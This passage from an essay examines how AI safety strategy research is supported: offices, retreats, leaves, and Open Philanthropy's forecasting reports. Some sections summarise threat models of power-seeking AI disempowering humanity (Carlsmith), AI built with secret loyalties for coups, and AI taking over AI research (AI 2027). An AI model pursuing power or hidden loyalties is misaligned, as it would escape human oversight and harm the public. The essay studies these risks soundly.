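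By 2025 LISA housed Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, several training programmes, and individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations, according to its *Overview*. LISA was still holding talks for large audiences in 2026.

### Cheap living in Blackpool

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR) offers people somewhere to live as well as work. Greg Colbourn founded it as the EA Hotel in 2018, in a former hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in northern England where property is cheap. He offered free room and board for up to two years to people working on effective altruism projects, including AI safety.

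Free room and board makes a researcher's savings last longer, which a free desk doesn't do. A researcher with $30,000 in savings who spends $2,500 a month on rent and food and $500 on everything else would run out of money in ten months. If somebody else provided the room and meals, the savings would last five years, far longer than the two years on offer. This could be worth more than an excellent office to someone who has no grant or is waiting four months for a decision on one.

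Blackpool's drawback is its distance from the AI companies and from the government in London, which makes residents depend heavily on whoever else is staying there. Free board is also likely to appeal more to people starting their careers, who most need an experienced critic, than to senior researchers with families. However, a cheap house there should be a good place to test the view of Habryka's acquaintances that people think better at a distance from Berkeley.

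### When everybody in the office agrees

A shared office can relieve a researcher's loneliness without exposing their most important assumptions to challenge. As in a closed research group, colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to question it, and those who doubt it may keep quiet if speaking up would hurt their reputation.

Agreement among such colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 100 people each estimate when AI will match human abilities, and that their errors are partly correlated. Their average is then only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent people:

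effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody makes the same mistake. If r is 0.1, the 100 estimates are equivalent to about nine independent ones. If eating lunch together every day raises r to 0.3, they are equivalent to about three. These correlations are invented. The problem is less serious for ordinary mistakes such as bugs, because only one person needs to spot them.

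The evidence of pressure to conform in Berkeley is suggestive at best. In October 2022 Habryka wrote that people there found it very hard to consider some of the most promising plans, such as slowing AI down. Influential people had also asked him to remove posts from LessWrong, including some that criticised OpenAI, without first trying to argue against them. Yet a reader who disagreed with him about closing the offices had the impression that they conveyed a strong sense that speeding up AI was bad. And by 2025 MIRI, also in Berkeley, was campaigning for an international halt. Either the pressure was weaker than Habryka thought or it didn't last.

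Inkhaven may even have made opinion more varied. One LessWrong regular complained that the site's most popular posts had begun to feel "corporate" by September 2025, but found that they covered a much broader range of subjects once the residents started writing. Most residents had little to lose by being odd, because they had paid for their places and were there for only a month.

From the start, LISA promised to support many different research agendas and to guard against groupthink, and its researchers' many outside ties should help. Its admission rules may work against that, because the heads of existing member organisations help choose new members partly for cultural fit. Under its *Membership overview*, LISA can also withdraw anyone's membership at its complete discretion. Any landlord might want such a rule, and there is no sign that LISA has used it to punish dissent, but a researcher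 who can't afford another office would still have a reason to avoid dissenting.

At Constellation, the pressure might come from the AI companies. Its staff support independent researchers as well as fellowship programmes for Anthropic and OpenAI. A strategist who concludes that both companies should stop training new models could be eating lunch with people who hope to work for them. Those people could tell her things about the companies that she wouldn't learn at the residence in Blackpool, but their presence could also make her reluctant to publish her conclusion.

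Part-time membership would reduce the risk. Somebody who spends two days a week in the office can get comments on drafts without making the office their whole social life. A host could also reserve 5% of its desks for competent people whose conclusions the admissions board disagrees with. At the Lightcone Offices, that would have cost about $70,000 a year.

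## Retreats, sabbaticals and leaves

People who already work on AI safety can also get time to think by stepping away from their usual work. On a retreat, a group goes away together for a few days or weeks. On a sabbatical or leave, one person stops their usual work for months and has a job to return to. Someone between jobs can take time to think for as long as their savings last.

| | Choice of topic | Freedom from deliverables | Secure income | Capable colleagues |
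|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Within the organisers' theme | Usually | No effect, since the ordinary job continues | Yes, for a few days |
| Sabbatical or leave | Wide, if the employer agrees | Usually | For a fixed term, if paid | Only if the person seeks them out |
| Time between jobs | Complete | Complete | Savings only | Only if the person seeks them out |

These breaks are short compared with the five years Bostrom spent on *Superintelligence*. A sceptic would say they mainly let people finish ideas from earlier work, so paying for breaks alone would achieve little. The usual reply is that a break can also lead people to agree on something or turn acquaintances into a team.

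### One result, before and after a workshop

MIRI held at least five research workshops in 2013, and MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* traces one result through the two years around them.

The result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Here the players are computer programs that can read each other's code and try to prove what the other will do. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever, but a theorem in logic guarantees that each will find its proof. FairBot's weakness is that it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect. PrudentBot, the most important program in the paper, cooperates with an opponent X only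 if it can prove two things:

X cooperates with PrudentBot

X defects against a program that always defects

PrudentBot therefore cooperates with copies of itself but takes advantage of programs that would cooperate with anyone.

The work began in December 2011, when Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich, posted a formal model of a theory of decision-making that others had sketched. Within two months a Stanford student had applied it to cooperation between programs. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician in Madison, then tried to formalise an older theory, but got little reaction from the few people who worked on the subject. On a trip to California in July 2012, he sought out Yudkowsky, Christiano and several others to discuss it, and they encouraged him to continue. In August Slepnev found a fatal flaw. LaVictoire repaired it in September, started writing a paper, and noticed in October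 that his program failed his own test of whether it was the best possible.

That was roughly the state of the work when MIRI's workshop began in April 2013. LaVictoire taught the others how his program worked, and adjusting it led them to a simpler class of programs. Two participants wrote software to check how any two such programs would play against each other. Near the end of the workshop, Christiano came up with PrudentBot. The paper still needed nine months of correction. At a workshop in September, a philosopher found that one proof was harder than LaVictoire had expected, so he cut that part. In December, Benya Fallenstein found and fixed a gap in another argument.

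The sceptic is about half right here. The workshop depended on sixteen months of earlier work, but PrudentBot and the checking software were both new, and neither came from the person who had been writing the paper. The finished paper had six authors. LaVictoire says it was one of three projects to come out of the workshop. MIRI picked it as one of its clearer examples of progress, so most retreats probably did less.

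Similarly, MIRI's December workshop led to seven short technical reports, and *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) credits several of the results partly to the July and November workshops and to research between them. This suggests a series of retreats, with ordinary work in between, is more useful than a single one.

### Retreats for teaching and recruiting

MIRI also ran longer retreats for people who were new to its research. Its 2016 summer fellows programme brought together 14 people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, for 16 days. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, they spent four days on a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and two on a course about MIRI's research. They then spent three days working together on research topics and three on forecasting practice, individual conversations and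 planning. They could hardly have produced much in three days of research, and MIRI mainly wanted to teach them. The 2015 programme had led to one full-time and two part-time hires at MIRI, which gives some support to the claim that retreats can build teams.

That same summer, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held a 22-day series of talks and workshops for more established researchers. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, though only about 15 were there on a typical day. The series led to some new collaborations, and MIRI received good feedback, but attendees thought it needed more structure. MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused. FHI's research scholars, who had two years rather than 22 days, had also struggled with too little structure.

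Attendance lists alone are weak evidence of a retreat's effect. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists Evan Hubinger and Alexander Turner as attending a weekend workshop for research interns in July 2018. Hubinger was lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* a year later, and Turner became one of the Long-Term Future Fund's better-known grantees. But both were already interns at research organisations, and nothing on the list connects their later work to that weekend.

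The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality from 2018, were shorter and more frequent. Participants spent four days at a house in Bodega Bay, on the California coast. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mix of general thinking tools and discussion of when advanced AI might arrive, what the technical problems are and which research might help. By 2023 MIRI had no more workshops planned.

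These workshops also helped MIRI decide whom to hire, which made them an awkward place to think freely. In *AIRCS Workshop*, a participant called Arthur describes finding it hard to be at a retreat and in a recruitment process at once. MIRI turned him down half a week later. Somebody involved in the decision confirmed that the workshop had been decisive, and thought this reasonable because Arthur had turned out to know too little about AI safety for the job. The decision may well have been fair, but a candidate who thinks the hosts' whole approach is mistaken has a good reason not to say so before getting an offer.

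Most of the large gatherings of 2025 were closer to conferences than to retreats. FAR.AI brought more than 300 researchers together before a machine-learning conference that December. Its *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) summarises talks on subjects from deceptive models to governance, but readers can't tell from a list of talks what anyone did differently afterwards. Lightcone's figures on the posts from Inkhaven, its writing residency, are better evidence of what people can produce in a few weeks away.

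### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute held its first large conference on AI in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Leading AI researchers attended, along with Bostrom and Elon Musk. Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, with a longer document of research priorities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote the first drafts. According to FHI, more than 5,000 people signed the letter, including researchers at Google DeepMind and Facebook.

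By 15 January Musk had promised $10 million for research. He gave the agreement among researchers as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). A week later the Future of Life Institute asked for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, the institute had planned to distribute $6 million of Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy added a contribution of its own. By that summer the institute had picked 37 teams to share about $7 million, an average of $189,000 each (Future of Life Institute, 2015).

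The conference seems to have created visible agreement among people whom other AI researchers respected. It didn't need to produce new ideas, because Bostrom had published the main arguments six months earlier in a book that Musk had already praised. *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* records that Nate Soares later called the event a turning point, the beginning of serious academic attention to the risks of AI. The conference also prompted a group of economists and business leaders to write their own letter proposing ways to make AI's economic effects good, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*.

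Musk might have given the money anyway, since he was worried about AI before he arrived. But without the letter, he would have had to decide almost alone that the subject was respectable, and the 37 teams would have found it harder to justify the work to their departments. The Puerto Rico meeting is the best evidence that a few days together can change a field by creating agreement. It is hard to copy because it depended on getting the right people to attend before many of them had taken a public position.

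### Karnofsky's leave from Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and was then one of its two chief executives, began a leave on 8 March 2023 to work directly on AI safety. In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he said he expected to be away for about three months, possibly longer, and would remain an employee at least at first. He thought AI might transform the world within the decade and wasn't sure making grants was the best thing he could do about it. If he decided to work on AI safety full-time, he planned to join or start another organisation.

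Few people could arrange a leave like this one. The other chief executive, Alexander Berger, took over completely, as he had during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021, so Karnofsky didn't have to answer questions about grants while he was away. The two men had been discussing the step for more than a year.

Karnofsky also planned to start by helping the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, with its work on safety standards that AI companies might accept. In July, less than five months after Karnofsky's leave began, Berger became sole chief executive. Karnofsky (2023), in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, explained that he would stay as director of AI strategy because he hadn't reached the point of wanting to join or start anything else.

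The standards became known as responsible scaling policies or if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, it will put certain protections in place and delay the model if they aren't ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

A month later, Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, but he couldn't see a large coalition forming around that. Some people thought the dangers were far-fetched, others expected companies to solve them in time, and others cared more about staying ahead of other countries. All of them could accept a pause that would happen only under stated conditions. He saw a risk that governments would treat companies' promises as a substitute for law, and said that regulation would have to be stricter.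 He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

In April 2024 Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, quotes him describing his plans there as a continuation of the past year's work. That September, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he set out the general idea for governments as well as companies. By then three leading companies had detailed policies and sixteen had said they would write one. He published a follow-up in December (Karnofsky, 2024). He later joined Anthropic to work on designing its own policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*.

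Anthropic's first policy was three years old in September 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The idea clearly counts as a lasting strategic contribution, but Karnofsky's share of it is harder to judge. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, names METR, Christiano and the British government alongside him as pioneers of the idea, and the Alignment Research Center had started before his leave did. The leave let him join a promising project and find out whether he should stay with it. He did most of the writing afterwards, in jobs that paid him to write.

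People disagree about whether the idea was right. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a new version, led by Karnofsky, that dropped the commitment to pause. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It kept its existing protections and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

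Others were angrier, and one critic in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that people had relied on the old promise when they chose their careers. Karnofsky guessed that there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He also said that his own writing had always presented such policies as a route to regulation, and had generally mentioned escape clauses for a company whose rivals didn't hold back. Another critic estimated that around 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans of this kind, and said people should instead have pressed governments to limit the computing power used in training. Karnofsky thought there had been even less political support for that. Neither can prove what a different campaign would have achieved, but the exchange shows how much can depend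 on a persuasive strategist.

### Leave as a trial of other work

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on his blog in June 2022 that he would take a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He stayed for two years. His main project was a method of marking a language model's text by replacing the random element in its choice of words with a secret pattern that software could later detect. OpenAI had built a prototype but not released it when he left to return to his university.

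Karnofsky and Aaronson, like the doctoral student who went to Redwood Research, left to join people already working on a problem. All three had a wide choice of topic in principle, but they used it to choose an employer or a project and then started work. This is a sensible use of a leave, because a person can find out in three months whether a new kind of work suits them and go back if it doesn't. But it is quite different from open reflection, and none of the three tried spending a leave alone.

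Karnofsky negotiated his leave as a chief executive, and Aaronson was a well-known professor. A formal sabbatical policy could give the same chance to staff with less influence. Universities traditionally allow a sabbatical after about six years, which would be of little use at an organisation founded in 2021. A more suitable rule might be three months' paid leave after every 33 months of work:

3 ÷ 36 ≈ 8% of staff time

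An organisation of 30 people would have two or three away at any time. The disruption is modest if their colleagues can cover for them, as Berger covered for Karnofsky, and much greater if the person on leave is the only one who understands a project.

The employer would also have to accept that some people won't come back to the same job. Karnofsky never returned to his, and had said in advance that he might not. An organisation could require people to stay for a year afterwards, but someone who has just concluded that it is working on the wrong problem should probably be free to leave.

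### *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner had no leave, grant or fellowship when he published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He had left OpenAI that spring. His essay, 165 pages long, argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was strikingly plausible by 2027, and that the American government would end up running a project to build superintelligence. He expected the computing power used in training to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2 times, and better algorithms to contribute as much again. Multiplied together, these give a measure he called effective compute:

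10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times as much each year

That is a thousandfold increase in three years. Politically, he argued that AI companies had to protect their models and methods from China, because whoever controlled them would have a decisive advantage.

Many people read it, and Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, lists himself among those whose views on the timing and risks of AI it influenced. It also started a fashion among investors for investing in data-centre suppliers and betting against software companies, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted by Varun (2026) in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*. It won't be three years old until June 2027, so it is too recent to count as a lasting contribution.

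Harris had the AI model Claude check the forecasts in March 2026, and Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, published another scorecard in June, also with a good deal of help from AI. Their main findings, with the position in late 2026 where it has changed, were:

| Forecast | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Enormous spending on AI infrastructure | Ahead of his projections; now rivals the American defence budget | Right |
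| Effective compute grows about tenfold a year | An audit in 2025 roughly supported this pace | On track |
| AI companies earn $100 billion a year by mid-2026 | At most $60 billion in March | Behind in spring |
| Openly available models fade | Chinese ones were three to six months behind the best | Wrong |
| AI can do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | AI speeds up research a great deal but doesn't yet do all of it alone | Open |
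| A government project by 2027 or 2028 | National-security involvement has grown, but there is no project | Open |

The forecast about openly available models matters more than its single row in the table suggests. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, guarding the best models delays others a little but doesn't keep the capability away from anyone. Edison thinks this weakens the essay's case for a government project. A reader replied that the free models were still far enough behind for a race to make sense, and that investors evidently agreed. Another, commenting on Harris's post, saw no arms race at all. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, also rates his forecasts about computing and energy above those about politics, as one might expect given that he had just worked at an AI company and not in a government.

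Aschenbrenner's investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, is a poor guide to whether he was right. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its near-collapse in July. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter because it had borrowed heavily to bet on AI shares, but it was still up 88.5% for the year by the end of September. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has since told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. He now earns money if people believe him, which wasn't true in the same way when he wrote the essay.

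The essay fits the sceptic's view of breaks better than the 2013 workshop does. Aschenbrenner can't have formed all its arguments in a few weeks, and he must have learned much of what he knew about computing and algorithms at OpenAI. Leaving gave him time to write. It also meant he no longer needed an employer's approval to publish, a freedom that none of the four protections covers. Karnofsky had somewhat less of that freedom, since he was on leave from a foundation that funded much of the field.

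Funders may still need to pay for this kind of work. Aschenbrenner could evidently afford to go without a salary for a while, but many people leaving smaller organisations cannot. Nobody has counted how many people spent a gap between jobs writing a long essay that no one read.

A funder could instead offer three months' pay to people who leave an AI company with an argument they want to write down. At $40,000 each, 25 grants would cost $1 million. The funder would have to decide within a week or two, because former employees' knowledge of the newest models soon goes out of date and most of them will have another job offer by then.

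## Permanent posts for strategic research

A strategy post is a salaried job in which strategic research is the assigned work. The holder has an income with no set end date and doesn't have to fit large questions around other duties. But the employer usually picks the question and expects a report at the end, so most of these posts provide time for strategic research without removing the pressure to produce deliverables.

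Having to deliver something can be useful. The employer often has a decision to make and wants research to inform it. A foundation deciding how much to spend on AI safety, for example, needs to know how soon powerful AI might arrive. The foundation gives an analyst a question, a few readers who will act on the answer, and a reason to finish. Aschenbrenner had to hope that someone would read his essay, and people living on grants often had nobody waiting for their work.

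Research done for a client may still have few readers. Cotra said in a 2021 interview that often hardly anyone read the reports people at Open Philanthropy had worked hard on, apart from their manager and a few decision-makers. She also found it hard to know when a report was done. Academic fields teach newcomers what counts as publishable work, but hers had no such convention.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know

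Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In 2019 it began "worldview investigations", which studied debatable beliefs on which its funding decisions depended, such as the belief that transformative AI had a fair chance of arriving by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The foundation wanted outsiders to be able to find flaws in its reasoning, and said it would count a change of mind as a major benefit.

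The work was harder than the foundation expected. Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, explained that each question drew on several fields but didn't fit the methods of any of them. Analysts had to learn several literatures without ever becoming experts in them, and constantly decide which points to examine closely. The team had started on several questions about AI risk but narrowed them to one, whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could arrive within a couple of decades. Despite its wealth, the foundation found it very hard to hire for the job and added only one person that year, Tom Davidson.

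Three of the resulting reports did most to shape later debate:

| | Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Tom Davidson, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | When could somebody afford to train transformative AI? | How likely is power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070? | How quickly will AI go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it? |
| Headline estimate | 2050s | About 5% | About three years, with full automation around 2043 |
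| Time taken | Probably over a year | Published within a year of his previous report | About a year and a half |
| Position in late 2026 | Date roughly 20 years too late | Untested; he raised it to over 10% in 2022 | Date too late; the feedback he modelled seems to have begun |

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra planned a fairly simple evaluation of arguments by the foundation's technical advisers, but it grew into a draft of more than 200 pages. She posted it in September 2020 and asked readers not to share its graphs widely, because the conclusions did not yet reflect the foundation's "institutional view" (Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*).

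Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 calculations. Cotra's median estimates of how many calculations transformative AI would need with 2020 methods ranged from about 10^28, based on what a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, to about 10^41, based on all of evolution. She weighted each estimate and left a 10% chance that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in its guide to the method.

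A simplified version shows why her date was so sensitive to one number. Suppose the gap to be crossed is twelve orders of magnitude, the rough figure that Astral Codex Ten uses, and that effective computing power grows by a constant factor g each year:

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

Cotra's figures implied that g was about 3.6, which gives 22 years, or 2042. Epoch's later measurements put it at 10.7, which gives 12 years, or 2032. Correcting only her figure for algorithmic progress, from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year, raises g to 8.3 and gives 13 years. Her own date was later than 2042 partly because she expected spending to run into the limits of the world economy.

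She said in the draft that the algorithm figure was the part she had researched least. She took it mainly from one paper on image recognition, then adjusted it towards slower progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems at the frontier than on easy ones like the one that paper studied.

Reviewers came close to finding the mistake. David Roodman, an economist at the foundation, read a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* mainly criticizes the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which combined rival estimates. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, and mentioned algorithms almost in passing. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for poorly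 known quantities. By then Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, arguing that biology tells us little about how much computation an artificial mind needs and that the dates were too late. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report didn't make. He said the method was the biggest input into his own view that didn't rest on trusting somebody's judgement.

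Cotra wrote the report for Karnofsky, who wanted to know whether transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within a couple of decades and didn't need an exact date. Her answer was yes, so her 20-year error mattered less than it might seem. But in 2016 Karnofsky had already put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%, so the report may have changed his grants less than it changed the public debate.

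### Carlsmith's chain of premises

In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky said the team would next examine what risks transformative AI might pose. The result was Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first released in April 2021. Carlsmith wanted to state the central argument for worry without relying on a sudden leap in AI's abilities or AI that maximises a single goal.

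Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps. By 2070, people will be able to build capable AI systems that make and follow plans (65%) and will have strong incentives to do so (80%). Building ones with safe goals will be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use (40%). Some of the unsafe ones will seek power in harmful ways (65%), they will go on to disempower all of humanity (40%), and this will be an existential catastrophe (95%). Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

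0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Yudkowsky calls this a "Multiple Stage Fallacy". An author can choose a moderate-looking probability at every stage and still reach a very small product, which is a particular problem if some disasters don't need every stage. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities more than doubles the result, to 12%. A commenter who recalled the process said Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the expert reviewers, so Carlsmith did hear from people far more worried than he was.

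In 2026, nobody can yet check a forecast of catastrophe by 2070, but its first step now looks much more likely than 65%. Raising that estimate to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives a 7.5% chance of catastrophe, so faster progress alone doesn't change the forecast very much. The difficulty of giving AI safe goals matters more, and people still disagree about it.

Dividing the argument into premises has let others work on parts of it. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises and looks for evidence on some of them. This is outside use, though only two years after the report came out. Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* still recommends a shorter version, but that doesn't count as outside use because Coefficient Giving was Carlsmith's employer.

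### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's model included an effect that Cotra had left out. As AI improves, it does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which produces better AI sooner. This change moved the median date for full automation from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch's figures for 2020 to 2025, it gave 2030. In February 2026 Alexander thought AI had barely begun to speed up its own development, but METR's assessment of Anthropic that November suggests this was no longer true.

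A careful client can delay publication, as the timing of this report shows. An engineer who helped with it recalls that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering comments and checking the results, and published in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. If he had published a rough version in early 2022, outsiders would have learned a year sooner that the foundation's best-known date was probably too late. The checks may have justified the wait for people deciding on grants, but everyone else might have been better off with the early spreadsheet.

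His model meets the three-year condition, since Alexander was still using it in 2026 to work out where the earlier forecast went wrong. Cotra's does too, partly because Kokotajlo used it. He recalls changing each parameter in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. He says that playing with the model changed his intuitions, though one critic thinks it odd to credit Cotra for forecasts so unlike her own.

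### Small organisations that choose their own questions

Forethought and the AI Futures Project are small nonprofits that employ people to do strategic research. Neither has one large client, and both choose their own questions and then have to find readers for their work.

Forethought's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, March 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Institutions would then have to deal with new weapons, the concentration of power and the status of digital minds in quick succession. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving all of these problems for advanced AI to solve later, because some decisions will come before such AI is available or will determine who controls it.

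A month later Davidson, who had moved to Forethought, published *AI-enabled coups* with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. The paper describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle: leaders could replace these people with AI that obeys only them, somebody could build secret loyalties into AI that others then rely on, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. It recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups, allow outside checks for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions.

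Other people have begun to use Forethought's work. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she highly recommends a related essay by Davidson, who points out that AI improving its own software is only one feedback loop. AI might also design better chips, and eventually run all the factories and mines that produce them.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Adding detail makes a forecast less likely to be true, but it gives readers more specific claims to dispute.

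Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have kept checking the scenario against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimate that events are moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They think it was very accurate about early 2026, when it predicted that AI would automate a lot of coding, but less accurate about the middle of the year. China had not merged its AI projects as predicted, and the leading companies' security was worse than in the scenario. Their worst numerical prediction was of how much the public would care about AI.

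The same update replaces part of their older method with a simple model. It predicts when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors assume that the extra speed AI gives those engineers, beyond what they could do alone, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guesses that AI already doubles their speed, that the extra part doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times:

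months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is about November 2027. The starting point is also uncertain. Those employees reported a fourfold speed-up, while a METR study found a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low.

These revisions go in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, months after newspapers had reported that he was pushing his dates back. The project's researchers thought those reports contained substantial errors and published a correction. An organisation that writes for everybody has to explain its changes of mind in public, rather than in a meeting with a single client.

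It also has to persuade critics to speak up in time. The *AI 2027* team interviewed Yudkowsky early on for advice. He disliked the title, which he thought would hurt their credibility when 2027 came, but he didn't tell them because he expected that saying so would have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team probably would have changed it.

The AI Futures Project has started to attract clients. It published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and proposals for American regulation in August, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. The July deadline delayed the group's forecasts, so even people who set their own agenda can lose time for open questions once others want answers.

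### Earlier fellowships and delayed returns

Some of these authors had earlier held positions that paid them to explore. Finnveden was a research scholar at FHI, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy. *AI-enabled coups* appeared more than four years after the forecasting piece he wrote as a scholar. Lifland and Romeo Dean began *AI 2027* as Astra fellows. Moorhouse had also worked at FHI. Hadshar managed its scholars programme, and Open Philanthropy later gave her $163,830 for two years of work on projects about the long-term future.

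A funder who judged the scholars programme in 2022 would have missed Finnveden's part in the coups paper, which is a good reason to keep tracing fellows for at least five years. This example is much weaker evidence that the fellowships caused the later work, because nobody has counted the fellows who produced nothing.

Davidson and Kokotajlo took other routes. Davidson learned to do this work in a permanent post, with a client who kept asking for it. Kokotajlo wrote a forecast in 2021, *What 2026 looks like*, but stopped before the end of the story. He then worked at OpenAI, and he says that *AI 2027*, which came later, was partly a way of keeping his promise to finish it. If a fellowship does pay off late, the fellow may need a job like these afterwards.

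### When the client narrows the question

A client pays for answers to its own questions, which may not include the most important one. Open Philanthropy cut its list of questions to one, about timing, because the investigations took so long. Carlsmith's report does not cover what anyone could do to reduce the risk. The foundation next asked Cotra to estimate how much risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove, as Cotra said in January 2021. A grantmaker wants to know this, but it is of little interest to a government. Davidson's paper on coups, which concerns people misusing AI rather than AI with goals of its own, came out after he had left the foundation.

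But narrow questions get answered. The scholars who could study anything struggled to tell whether they were making progress, while Open Philanthropy's small team published several substantial reports in 2020 and early 2021. Its analysts also produced tools that could be used on questions nobody had assigned, as when Kokotajlo arrived at a much earlier date. A client could reduce the problem without giving up much by letting each analyst choose every third project. An analyst who spent 18 months on each report would then choose one or two of the four written in six years.

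### When a funder's analysts shape the field

People who depend on a foundation's money have a reason to agree with its analysts. Yudkowsky made this charge in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to rest on roughly those premises. He compared the situation to a sinking ship on which somebody in an expensive suit tells the passengers that it has a 10% chance of going down within a week.

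People who had worked with the foundation replied. One agreed that in 2020 its median forecast for AI was in effect about 30 years away and its estimate of the risk of ruin about 10%, but said that most of its technical research grants would have been the same with an earlier date. Its staff gave extra weight to worlds where AI came soon because they thought they could do more good in them. Karnofsky said he had spent significant time between 2016 and 2022 asking what the foundation should do if AI were only ten, five or three years away.

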